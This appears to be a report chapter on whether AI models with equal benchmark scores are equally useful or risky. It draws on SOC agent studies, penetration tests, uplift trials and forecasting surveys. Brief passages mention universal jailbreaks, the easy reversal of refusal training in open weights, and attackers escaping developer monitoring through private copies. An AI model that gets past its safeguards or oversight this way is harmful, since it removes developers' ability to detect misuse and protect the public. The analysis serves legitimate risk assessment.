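An agent's design can also affect how many attacks it misses. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity and had agents decide which of 1,247 alerts to escalate. Five common designs, all using the same model, missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the 225 attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because a search returned nothing, even though they might have searched in the wrong place. When one design reviewed its own decisions, it corrected 16 but made 79 correct ones wrong.

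In the researchers' own design, a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. This design missed 7 attack alerts (3.1 percent) and wrongly escalated about 12 harmless ones. Qwen3.5 9B, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card, did almost as well in the same design.

However, the researchers' breakdown of the alerts suggests a much simpler method. Two rules about web requests that ended in errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest, missing 5 attack alerts and raising no false alarms, without using an AI model. This method would fail on a network where ordinary visitors also trigger the rules, and the agents' error rates might be quite different there too.

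### One university network, several harnesses

Organisations also use penetration testing, in which they invite people to attack their defences. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents test the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. They ranked participants by the difficulty and seriousness of what each one found. The table shows where the agents placed among the 15 ranked participants and what share of their reported findings were valid.

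| Harness | Model | Rank | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, directed by a mix of models | 2 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 7 | 55% |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 11 | 57% |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 57% |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 15 | 80% |

GPT-5 ranked 7th, 11th or 15th depending on its harness. The ranking excludes three other harnesses, which submitted no findings. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 had scored 48.6 percent in ARTEMIS, the researchers' own harness, and 45.9 percent in CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute that difference to chance. The puzzles were too short to show the benefit of a harness built for many hours of work on a large network.

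The model mattered as well. Changing the models in ARTEMIS moved the agent from 7th to 2nd place and raised its share of valid findings from 55 to 82 percent. But each setup ran only once, so luck may account for some of these gaps.

Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. The one who came first had studied the outside of the network at length before the test, and Lin and colleagues say that this familiarity sped up the work. A ranking of skill on a live network therefore partly reflects local knowledge, even among experts.

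### What a clean experiment would need

Lin and colleagues kept the network fixed while changing models and harnesses, but no analysts worked with the agents. None of the field studies of analysts compares two models with the same staff and data. Banstola and colleagues came closest. Their analysts could choose among three models for each ticket, but the paper reports no comparison, and analysts reran only one ticket with a different model. Microsoft (2025) says its product teams can use ExCyTIn-Bench to compare models before choosing one for a feature, but that test uses Alpine Ski House's logs. Microsoft says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day, so it has plenty of real data for a live comparison.

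The opposite experiment, testing one model and harness in several SOCs, is also missing. Without either experiment, a good result in the field could be due to the model, unusually complete logs, or the kind of analyst who volunteers to try new tools.

A SOC could separate these causes by randomly assigning each new alert to model A or model B and, independently, randomizing whether the model can search old tickets and notes about the network. The harness and the analysts would stay the same, and the analysts wouldn't know which model had written a draft. If the performance gap between A and B shrank when both could search, local records would be making up for the weaker model. If the gap grew, the stronger model would be making better use of the records.

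Alerts from the same incident would have to go to the same model, or an analyst might use what she learned from one model's draft to correct the other's. Independent reviewers would have to judge the verdicts, because the draft may have swayed an analyst who read it. Random assignment is feasible in this field. IT Brief UK reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, with support from the vendor Dropzone AI, randomly assigned 148 people to investigate simulated incidents with or without AI, but that trial didn't compare models.

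The greatest difficulty is that real attacks are rare. Suppose one model misses 5 percent of attack alerts and the other misses 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the SOC would need about 430 attack alerts for each model. Few organisations see that many genuine attacks in a reasonable time, so the researchers would have to stage most of the attacks on the live network without telling the analysts which were staged.

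## What trials with human users show

No security team has run an experiment that keeps the analysts the same and changes the model. Researchers in other fields have run a simpler experiment, the uplift trial, in which some people work with AI and others without it. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have. A benchmark can't measure uplift because it has no human user.

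### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly choose which participants may use AI. The rest form a control group, which can usually still use the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. With enough participants, the two groups should be about equally able and motivated, so a clear difference in their results can be attributed to AI access. Researchers have run uplift trials in biology, programming and education, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study of cyberattacks.

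There are two common ways to express the result:

difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

ratio = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

If AI raises the success rate from 2 to 4 percent, the rate doubles but rises by only 2 percentage points. Reporting only the doubling can make a rare success sound common.

In an essay on the lessons of one biology trial, METR (2026) points out that uplift trials measure what a model can do and how well people use it, combined. Suppose a model answers correctly 90 percent of the time when someone asks clearly, 60 percent of users ask clearly, and 70 percent of those who get a correct answer act on it. The share of users who benefit is

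0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 38 percent

A weaker model that answers correctly 60 percent of the time would give the same result if 90 percent of its users asked clearly. The trial's result alone therefore doesn't show how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the way users ask.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest biology trial, held in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google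 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen questions about dangerous biology.

Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory work. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The tasks represented parts of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, with safer materials in place of dangerous ones. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), and five in the internet group (6.6 percent). Experts and forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent. Active Site gives these success rates for the separate tasks:

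| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in success at growing cells became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80 percent succeeded with AI and 63 percent without).

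The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse on all three combined. Luck could easily explain this. If success on one task were unrelated to success on the others, multiplying the rates would give

0.69 × 0.16 × 0.18 ≈ 2.0 percent with AI

0.55 × 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 1.2 percent without AI

or one or two people in the AI group and one in the internet group. The actual numbers were higher, probably because a few people were good at everything. If one or two of those people had landed in the other group, the AI group would have come out ahead.

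Hong and colleagues therefore also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true ratio given the data and the model's assumptions, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI helped at all is about 86 percent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a result from the registered measure would have been.

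AI also seems to have helped people get further. The researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got at least that far. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. The gap on that task might have looked larger if the trial had lasted only four weeks, and more people in both groups might have finished if it had lasted a year.

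The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of success.

### Wrong answers and missed chances

The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent of its members never uploaded a picture of their work, which might have made it easier for a model to identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

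The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They did worse at analyzing particular DNA sequences, and often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI made their first request for materials sooner, but their requests were right about as often as the other group's.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, part of which is planning that can be done at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people had requested the right materials and only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded, which suggested that the rest had failed at the hands-on work. But many had requested several options, including wrong ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people had a workable plan in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 41 percent. The people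 who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have succeeded as often even with a correct plan. Still, bad planning, some of it on the models' advice, stopped many people before their manual skill mattered.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. Repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

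An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was too small to be conclusive. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a routine three-day task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do alone.

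While preparing the pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. A test of written biology questions would not have revealed this fault. Switching to o1, which used text, seemed to fix it.

### A trial at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) found much larger uplift. Novices worked on questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions for two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one coding task each, either with or without AI.

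In a study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of about 3.4, though they still got most of the questions wrong. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.

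They nevertheless beat experts without AI on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. Yet the models often did better when no novice was involved:

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) |

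On the first test, someone who copied the model's answers would have scored nearly twice the average for novices using AI. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models gave conflicting ones. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking an answer helps only if the person can tell whether it is right, and these novices often couldn't.

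Novices most clearly did better than the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. But their lead may not be real, because a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online.

On one long virology task, people with AI scored no better than people without it (0.534 versus 0.582). Both groups had the research paper describing the central method, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the part of the work where AI would have helped most. They also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, which makes the result less reliable. Still, it illustrates that uplift depends on what people already have without AI. A model that gives large uplift to someone starting from nothing could give very little to someone with a good textbook.

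### How both biology results can hold

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the larger uplift in the computer-based trial can't be due to better models. The trials differed in their tasks and in what people had to do with the answers.

Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy before she can say exactly why. Text answers convey tacit knowledge poorly, which may be why participants valued videos so much. Most biology benchmarks don't test this knowledge. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw laboratory data, because existing tests may miss the ambiguity of everyday experiments. But this benchmark tests how AI agents interpret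 the data and doesn't require anyone to carry out the experiment.

Tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. More than half the internet group managed to grow cells, although researchers had expected this to be especially hard for novices because it seemed to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. It was also the task on which AI seemed to help most. Assembling DNA includes much more work that a model could do on a screen, yet the AI group did no better at it than the internet group. For that task, the models' errors matter at least as much as the novices' lack of manual skill.

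A long task can also hide uplift. Suppose AI doubles the share of novices who plan a job correctly, from 40 to 80 percent, but only 5 percent of people in either group can do the manual part. Then 4 percent of the AI group and 2 percent of the control group finish. With 77 people in each group, that is about three people compared with one or two. AI has doubled the success rate, but the difference is too small for any statistical test to distinguish from chance. A test made up of short questions would clearly show the same improvement in planning.

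People in the laboratory trial could also retry as often as they liked, so someone without AI who failed on Monday could watch a video and succeed on Friday. In a task like that, AI may save days of work without changing how many people have succeeded by the end.

Skill in prompting matters too. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks and use the correct technical terms. A novice may not know these terms, may leave out a fact the model needs, and may not notice a wrong answer. Using the models more didn't clearly help, since the people who exchanged the most text with them were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

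If two models tie on well-written questions but only one copes with vague ones, experts might find them equally useful while novices don't.

### Developers who already knew the job

The biology trials tested novices. METR ran a trial with people who knew their work extremely well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

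change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but their tasks took 19 percent longer with it (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent longer). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster. A company that asks its staff whether a new model helps could therefore be told that it speeds up their work when it actually slows them down.

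Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons and found evidence for five. The programmers expected too much of AI, and they knew their code so well that they needed little help with it. The projects were large and complicated, averaging over a million lines. The AI was unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. It also lacked the programmers' tacit knowledge of the projects, such as why an odd-looking piece of code had to stay as it was.

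The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) estimated that AI made the returning programmers 18 percent faster, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower, and the new programmers 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped.

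METR thinks both figures are probably too low because some programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the experiment, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined said they held back certain tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the rest. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, a saving of 25 percent. If she holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers measure only the other six, where AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 55, a saving of about 8 percent.

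METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. Some programmers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

### Students with an AI tutor

People can also do worse with AI over a whole university term. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 2,379 students at a large American university, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would put an average student with the tutor at about the 36th percentile of those without it. Students with the tutor also participated much less in the course's online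 activities. Across all courses, the drop in grades was smaller (0.29 standard deviations) and statistically less certain.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts what appears to be the same trial with another by the same researcher, in which a little mathematics practice with AI may have helped struggling pupils aged about 11 to 14. The two tutors were different products, so the students' ages may not explain the different results. A model can be good at producing answers and still leave its users knowing less. Grades measure what students learned, whereas the biology trials measured what people could do while AI was helping them.

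### What these trials establish about tied models

These trials all compare using AI with not using it, rather than comparing two models with equal benchmark scores. In most of them, the participants with AI used a mix of models. Active Site's participants could switch freely between three companies' models, and two new models came out before the trial ended. METR's programmers could use any AI tool. Even if one model had been twice as useful as another, the difference would have been very hard to detect in these trials.

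The trials show that a model's benchmark score doesn't reliably predict how well people will perform with its help. Models that had beaten experts on virology questions helped novices a great deal with tasks at a computer but gave them little measurable help in a laboratory. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a novice with an open-weight model can do what an expert does just because the model scores as well as an expert.

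That mistake differs from assuming that models with equal scores are equally useful. Both models may fall short of their scores by the same amount, as with the patches that METR's maintainers rejected. Active Site's results may even be a better guide to open-weight models than to closed ones of equal ability, because its participants used models without the usual safety filters.

The evidence on users could also weaken the argument from deployment. In the computer-based trial, novices scored about 24 points below the models on the molecular biology test. If novices fail to use that much of a leading closed model's ability, a skilled person could easily get more done with an open-weight model that is several months behind.

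### The missing trial

A trial that addressed parity directly would cross two models with two kinds of user. The researchers would choose a closed model A and an open-weight model B that score the same on tests relevant to the job, to within rerun noise. They would recruit novices and people experienced in the work, then randomly assign half of each group to each model. These are invented success rates:

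| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Experienced users | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

With these results, parity would hold for experienced users and fail for novices, perhaps because model B needs more precise instructions. A company with skilled staff could switch to B without loss, while someone worried about novices misusing AI would have less reason to treat B as A's equal. A trial with only one kind of user would miss this. The quantity to estimate is the interaction, or how much the gap between the models changes with experience:

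interaction = (A<sub>novice</sub> − B<sub>novice</sub>) − (A<sub>experienced</sub> − B<sub>experienced</sub>)

which is 20 points here. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) already covers one side of this design, since it has workers with different expertise use the same agent on the same realistic task. Adding a second, tied model would supply the other.

An experienced biologist may be new to prompting, so the researchers should measure both subject experience and AI experience before the trial and balance the groups on each.

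A trial comparing two models should run both in the same harness and interface, with their names hidden. Earlier trials couldn't hide from participants whether they had AI, but this one could hide which model they had. Everyone would get AI, so programmers who refuse to work without it would have no reason to stay away. Another round could run each model in its usual harness, to show how much of any gap comes from the deployment.

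The trial would still need a smaller group without AI to show whether either model helps with the task. If neither does, the two will tie however different they are, and the tie would not be evidence of parity. Active Site's core tasks would have had this problem, because so few people finished them. A harmless task that about half the participants can complete would be far more informative, with graders recording how far everyone else got.

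The researchers would have to use the same version of each model throughout the trial. That is easy for B, because they can keep its weights on their own computers, but A's developer would have to promise not to change the model.

The greatest obstacle is the number of people required. With success rates around half, a trial needs roughly 200 people in each of the four groups, or 800 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point interaction at the usual significance level. Active Site's trial had 153. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter significance level for new findings, which would raise the total to about 1,300. A small trial will usually fail to find a difference between two models, so that result doesn't show that they are equally useful. To show that, researchers would have to state in advance what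 gap is too small to matter. Ruling out a gap of 10 points would take about 430 people per model.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. METR says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants, since most of the costs are fixed. The laboratory and software costs are fixed, but splitting the same participants among more models makes each comparison less precise.

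Short tasks would reduce the number of people needed. If each person did eight tasks, four with each model in random order, the researchers could compare each person's results with the two models, so differences in ability between people would matter much less. METR got 246 results from 16 programmers in a similar way. But people may carry habits from one model to the other, which would make the models look more alike than they are to someone who uses only one.

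## How risk assessments should weigh deployment

Risk assessors can't wait for that trial. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a government has to decide what to prepare for, using benchmark scores, studies of harnesses and trials of older models. When a model matches another on benchmarks but is deployed in a poorer setup, how much they should discount it depends on the question they want to answer.

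### Four questions about harm

An assessor looking at an open-weight model that ties with a leading closed one may want to know any of the following:

- Could a determined, skilled group do serious harm with it?
- How many less skilled people could?
- How long will it be until a dangerous capability is available without safeguards?
- How much risk would releasing this model add?

A skilled group can write its own harness, train the model further, rent computers and keep trying, so the tools that ordinary users have on release day hardly matter. The assessor needs to know the best performance anyone could get out of the model, and whether the group has the materials and manual skill for the rest of the job. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* takes this approach in rating the Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. OpenAI uses the rating to mean that, with the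 right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Less skilled people depend much more on ready-made tools and on a model that can handle vague requests, and they may give up when it refuses. Uplift trials are the most direct evidence of how many would succeed. The assessor also has to estimate how many people would try, and can't learn this from testing a model.

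How soon a capability is available without safeguards depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, but the risk also depends heavily on the safeguards themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack tasks or the biology tasks that could be misused, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Someone planning an attack could therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is less capable.

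The risk that a release adds is its marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk if the model is released − risk if it isn't

The second term includes everything people could do anyway with existing models, the internet and their own skills. The risk implied by a benchmark tie therefore depends on which existing model the new one matches. If it ties with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, its release probably adds little risk. If it ties with a closed model whose developer blocks misuse, its release could add a lot, even though the best available capability hasn't improved. The closed model still contributes to the existing risk, because users sometimes get past its safeguards. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in models from Google and xAI. But those developers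 can repair their safeguards once they learn of a jailbreak.

Assessors can also underestimate risk if they consider only the marginal risk of each release. Suppose five open-weight models come out in a year, and each raises the expected number of successful attacks by two over its predecessor. Each increase looks minor, but together they add ten expected attacks. Assessors can catch this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date.

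### Many novices or a few skilled teams

An invented example shows why one discount doesn't suit every question. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people and 20 skilled teams try to carry out some kind of attack with a new model:

1,000 × 2% = 20 expected successes by unskilled people

20 × 20% = 4 expected successes by skilled teams

If 1.5 percent of the unskilled people and 15 percent of the teams would have succeeded without the model, then 15 of the successful attacks by unskilled people and 3 of those by teams would have happened anyway. The model therefore adds 5 attacks by unskilled people and 1 by a skilled team.

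Suppose the 2 and 20 percent success rates assume a good harness, but the model comes with a poor one that halves the unskilled people's successes from 20 to 10. The skilled teams write their own harness, so they still succeed 4 times. An assessor who halves both groups' successes because of the poor harness will predict a total of 12 instead of 14.

That looks like a small error, but the attacks may not be equally harmful. If a skilled team's attack does 100 times as much damage as an unskilled person's, the expected damage is

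10 + 4 × 100 = 410 units

and the assessor who halves everything predicts 210. Nearly all the missing damage comes from people to whom the discount didn't apply.

For some harms, a single success would be a catastrophe. If the teams' chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.2)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 99 percent

If 20 teams each have an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent. Halving each team's chance to 10 percent lowers this only to 88 percent. With two teams, the same change would lower it from 36 to 19 percent. The number of capable groups who want to do harm can therefore matter more than a precise estimate of what the harness adds, and benchmark scores don't measure that number.

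### Discounting a tied model too much

If an assessment lowers its estimate of a model's risk because of the tools available at release, that estimate can go out of date, since people keep the weights and continue to build software for them. For example, the researcher clearbluejar cut a small model's list of approved security findings from 30 to 5 by adding one checking stage. An assessor who had tested the model a week earlier might have dismissed it as useless.

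Cheap repeated attempts can also make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

At the prices AISI found, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 70 runs. This calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that a failed run has no consequences beyond its price. Both assumptions are reasonable for someone testing an exploit on a private copy of a program, but on a live network an early failure might alert the defenders.

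People who have the weights can change the model as well as the software around it. AISI notes that they can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Extra training can also improve performance. In one harness, it roughly doubled the Nebius model's coding score.

The lack of monitoring also helps attackers. A closed model's developer can notice suspicious requests, ban the account and strengthen the safeguards. AISI points out that developers permanently lose these options when they release the weights. Someone with a private copy can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, so the authorities also lose a chance of early warning.

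### Discounting a tied model too little

An assessor can also go wrong by assuming that users will succeed as often as the model does in tests. Suppose the model in the invented example correctly answers 40 percent of the test questions about the attack. An assessor who used that figure as the success rate of its unskilled users would estimate 400 successful attacks instead of 20.

Overestimating the risk diverts money and staff. A government expecting hundreds of capable novices might spend so much on screening ordinary customers of laboratory suppliers that it has too little left to investigate a few skilled groups. Developers might tighten their safeguards until their models refuse legitimate scientific questions. If the predicted attacks don't come, officials may take the next warning less seriously.

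Restricting open-weight models also has drawbacks, which an assessor should weigh only against real reductions in risk. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to particular tasks and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open weights. Defenders use these models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences built for one attack can stop millions more.

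Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The slow repairs after Anthropic's Mythos Preview findings support his point about speed. But how much damage a particular open-weight model would do also depends on who uses it to attack.

### How a trial changed forecasters' minds

The Active Site laboratory trial let researchers see how far people revise their risk estimates when users do worse than expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the trial's results came out. It covered 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts.

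The median respondent expected 27 percent of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. The virologists' median was 40 percent and the superforecasters' was 16 percent. The groups are small, so their order could partly be luck, but the virologists overestimated the novices despite knowing the laboratory work well.

Survey respondents also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's result, and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

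The actual success rate was about a fifth of what the median respondent had expected, but the median estimate of risk fell by only a third. The smaller drop is reasonable because the trial tested novices, while an outbreak could also come from a skilled group or a laboratory accident, and the result provides little evidence about either. The respondents' estimates also differed from one another far more than they changed. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

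Parry and colleagues then asked respondents how they would estimate outbreak risk if a 2026 repeat of the trial had different results. The median estimate was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent did, and 1.3 percent if half did. Estimated risk therefore rose a little more than fourfold when novices' success rose tenfold. Collecting these estimates in advance is useful because people commit to what a result would mean before they know whether they like it.

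After seeing the 2025 result, respondents expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent if it were repeated in 2030. The 2026 figure may be too low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in October that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. His remark is a reason not to assume that the mid-2025 result still holds, although it gives no figures and can't replace a published trial.

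### Regular trials alongside benchmarks

Luca Righetti, who ran the trial with Active Site, proposes in his essay for METR that researchers run large trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Developers usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training a model to its planned release, too little time for an eight-week trial of each one. They would still run benchmarks on every model, and researchers would use the trials to check how well those scores predict what users achieve.

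If a trial finds almost no uplift from models that score 60 on a biology benchmark, an assessor could tentatively assume the same of a new model that scores 61 until the next trial. The trial's evidence would not cover a model that scores 80, so the assessor would have to assume more uplift or wait for the next trial.

Skilled staff are harder to find than money for these trials. The trial took four people over a year of full-time work, but it cost less than LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark whose cost Righetti puts at $2.9 million. The trial addressed only whether novices could do laboratory work. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for original research.

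Righetti limits the proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, so a trial after release comes too late. Because open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers could partly solve this problem by testing a closed model when it comes out and using the result to judge open-weight models that reach the same level months later. They would need to remove the closed model's safeguards for the trial, as Active Site did.

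A trial may understate what people will eventually do with a model. Many participants are slow to learn how to use it well, and Righetti notes that other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. Trials can also overstate real use. Active Site gave its participants all the materials they needed, whereas an attacker would have to obtain them without attracting attention. Righetti says nobody yet knows which effect is larger. He argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to develop.

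### The lag as time to prepare

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period the "defender's window" and urges governments to help defenders find and fix weaknesses while it lasts.

The useful part of that time may be shorter or longer than the lag:

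time to prepare = lag + attackers' set-up time − defenders' waiting time

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one after five months, attackers need another month to build a harness, and defenders wait two months for access to the closed model. The defenders then have a four-month head start. A cautious assessor would set the attackers' set-up time to zero, because a skilled group can build its harness on an older model and switch to the new one the day its weights come out.

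Developers can shorten defenders' wait for a model by giving them access before the public gets it. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Google temporarily withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public. Limited release helps defence only if the people who get access maintain important software or protect important networks.

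The lag of four to seven months that AISI estimated in July is less time than it sounds. Five months into Anthropic's programme for fixing the flaws Mythos Preview had found, only about a tenth of them had reached a maintainer. If defenders need longer than the lag to fix flaws, finding them faster won't help much, and the assessor should recommend spending on repairs.

### What the European code requires

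The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the most detailed rules on these points. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause very large-scale harm. Signing it is voluntary for developers, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as guidance for meeting binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

Signatories have to consider both the model and what surrounds it, including the software that people may build it into and the computing power available to run it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect others to use it. Examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and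 extra computing time. A developer who tested a model only in a plain harness on a small budget would not meet this requirement if likely attackers could get more out of it.

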